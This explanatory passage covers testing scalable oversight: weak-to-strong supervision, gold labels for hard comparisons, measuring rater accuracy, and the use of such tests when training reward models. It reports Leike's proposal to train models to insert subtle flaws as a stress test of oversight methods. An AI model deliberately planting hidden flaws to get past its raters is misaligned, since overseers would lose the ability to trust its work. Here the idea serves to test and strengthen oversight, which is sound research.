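A task with known answers may be easier for a model than an equally difficult task without them, because people have written about the answers and the model may have read them during its original training. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had learned without labels. A weak classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a stronger model, which reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. So a model can outperform its supervisor even when nobody has shown it the categories before, although people could still check the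 images.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test that come closer to the hardest comparisons. One would use tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, with the experts' answers as gold labels. The other would use research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. Both would show how well a model does on tasks its raters can't judge, but not on tasks that no one can judge. Extending the trend to that last group is risky, because the chess models' gains ran out somewhere between the easy puzzles and the hardest ones.

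Some hard tasks avoid the problem because a computer can check the result. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

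### Training, measuring and testing with hard items

A developer can use hard comparisons to train a reward model, to measure how accurate raters are, and to test better forms of oversight. When raters label a comparison no better than chance, the developer has a reason to leave it out of training, but still needs the prompt and the two responses for the other two purposes.

Measuring accuracy requires gold labels for a sample of hard items. If an engineer has identified the sound program in each of 400 pairs of one kind, the developer can check whether raters perform at chance on those pairs and repeat the measurement as the policy changes. The sample has to include the policy's newer programs, because their flaws may be subtler.

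The same pairs can show whether a debate, an assistant or extra time helps raters. They also provide gold labels for comparing reward models trained with and without the raters' hard comparisons, which would settle part of the dispute over whether to delete those comparisons. If the model trained only on easy comparisons picks the sound program 70% of the time while raters are at 50%, its training has carried over at least to pairs this hard. The test is fair only if neither model trains on the engineer's labels.

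Leike expects expert labels to run out as tasks get harder, and suggests planting flaws instead, as in the earlier test for misleading assistants. The original program can have flaws of its own, because the altered version is probably still worse. Leike also suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible, which would test an oversight method against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

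The developer can also use these test results to decide when to return hard comparisons to training. If a new tool raises raters' accuracy on the 400 pairs from 50% to 65%, a gain well outside the margin of error, the developer can send the stored programs to raters again with the tool.
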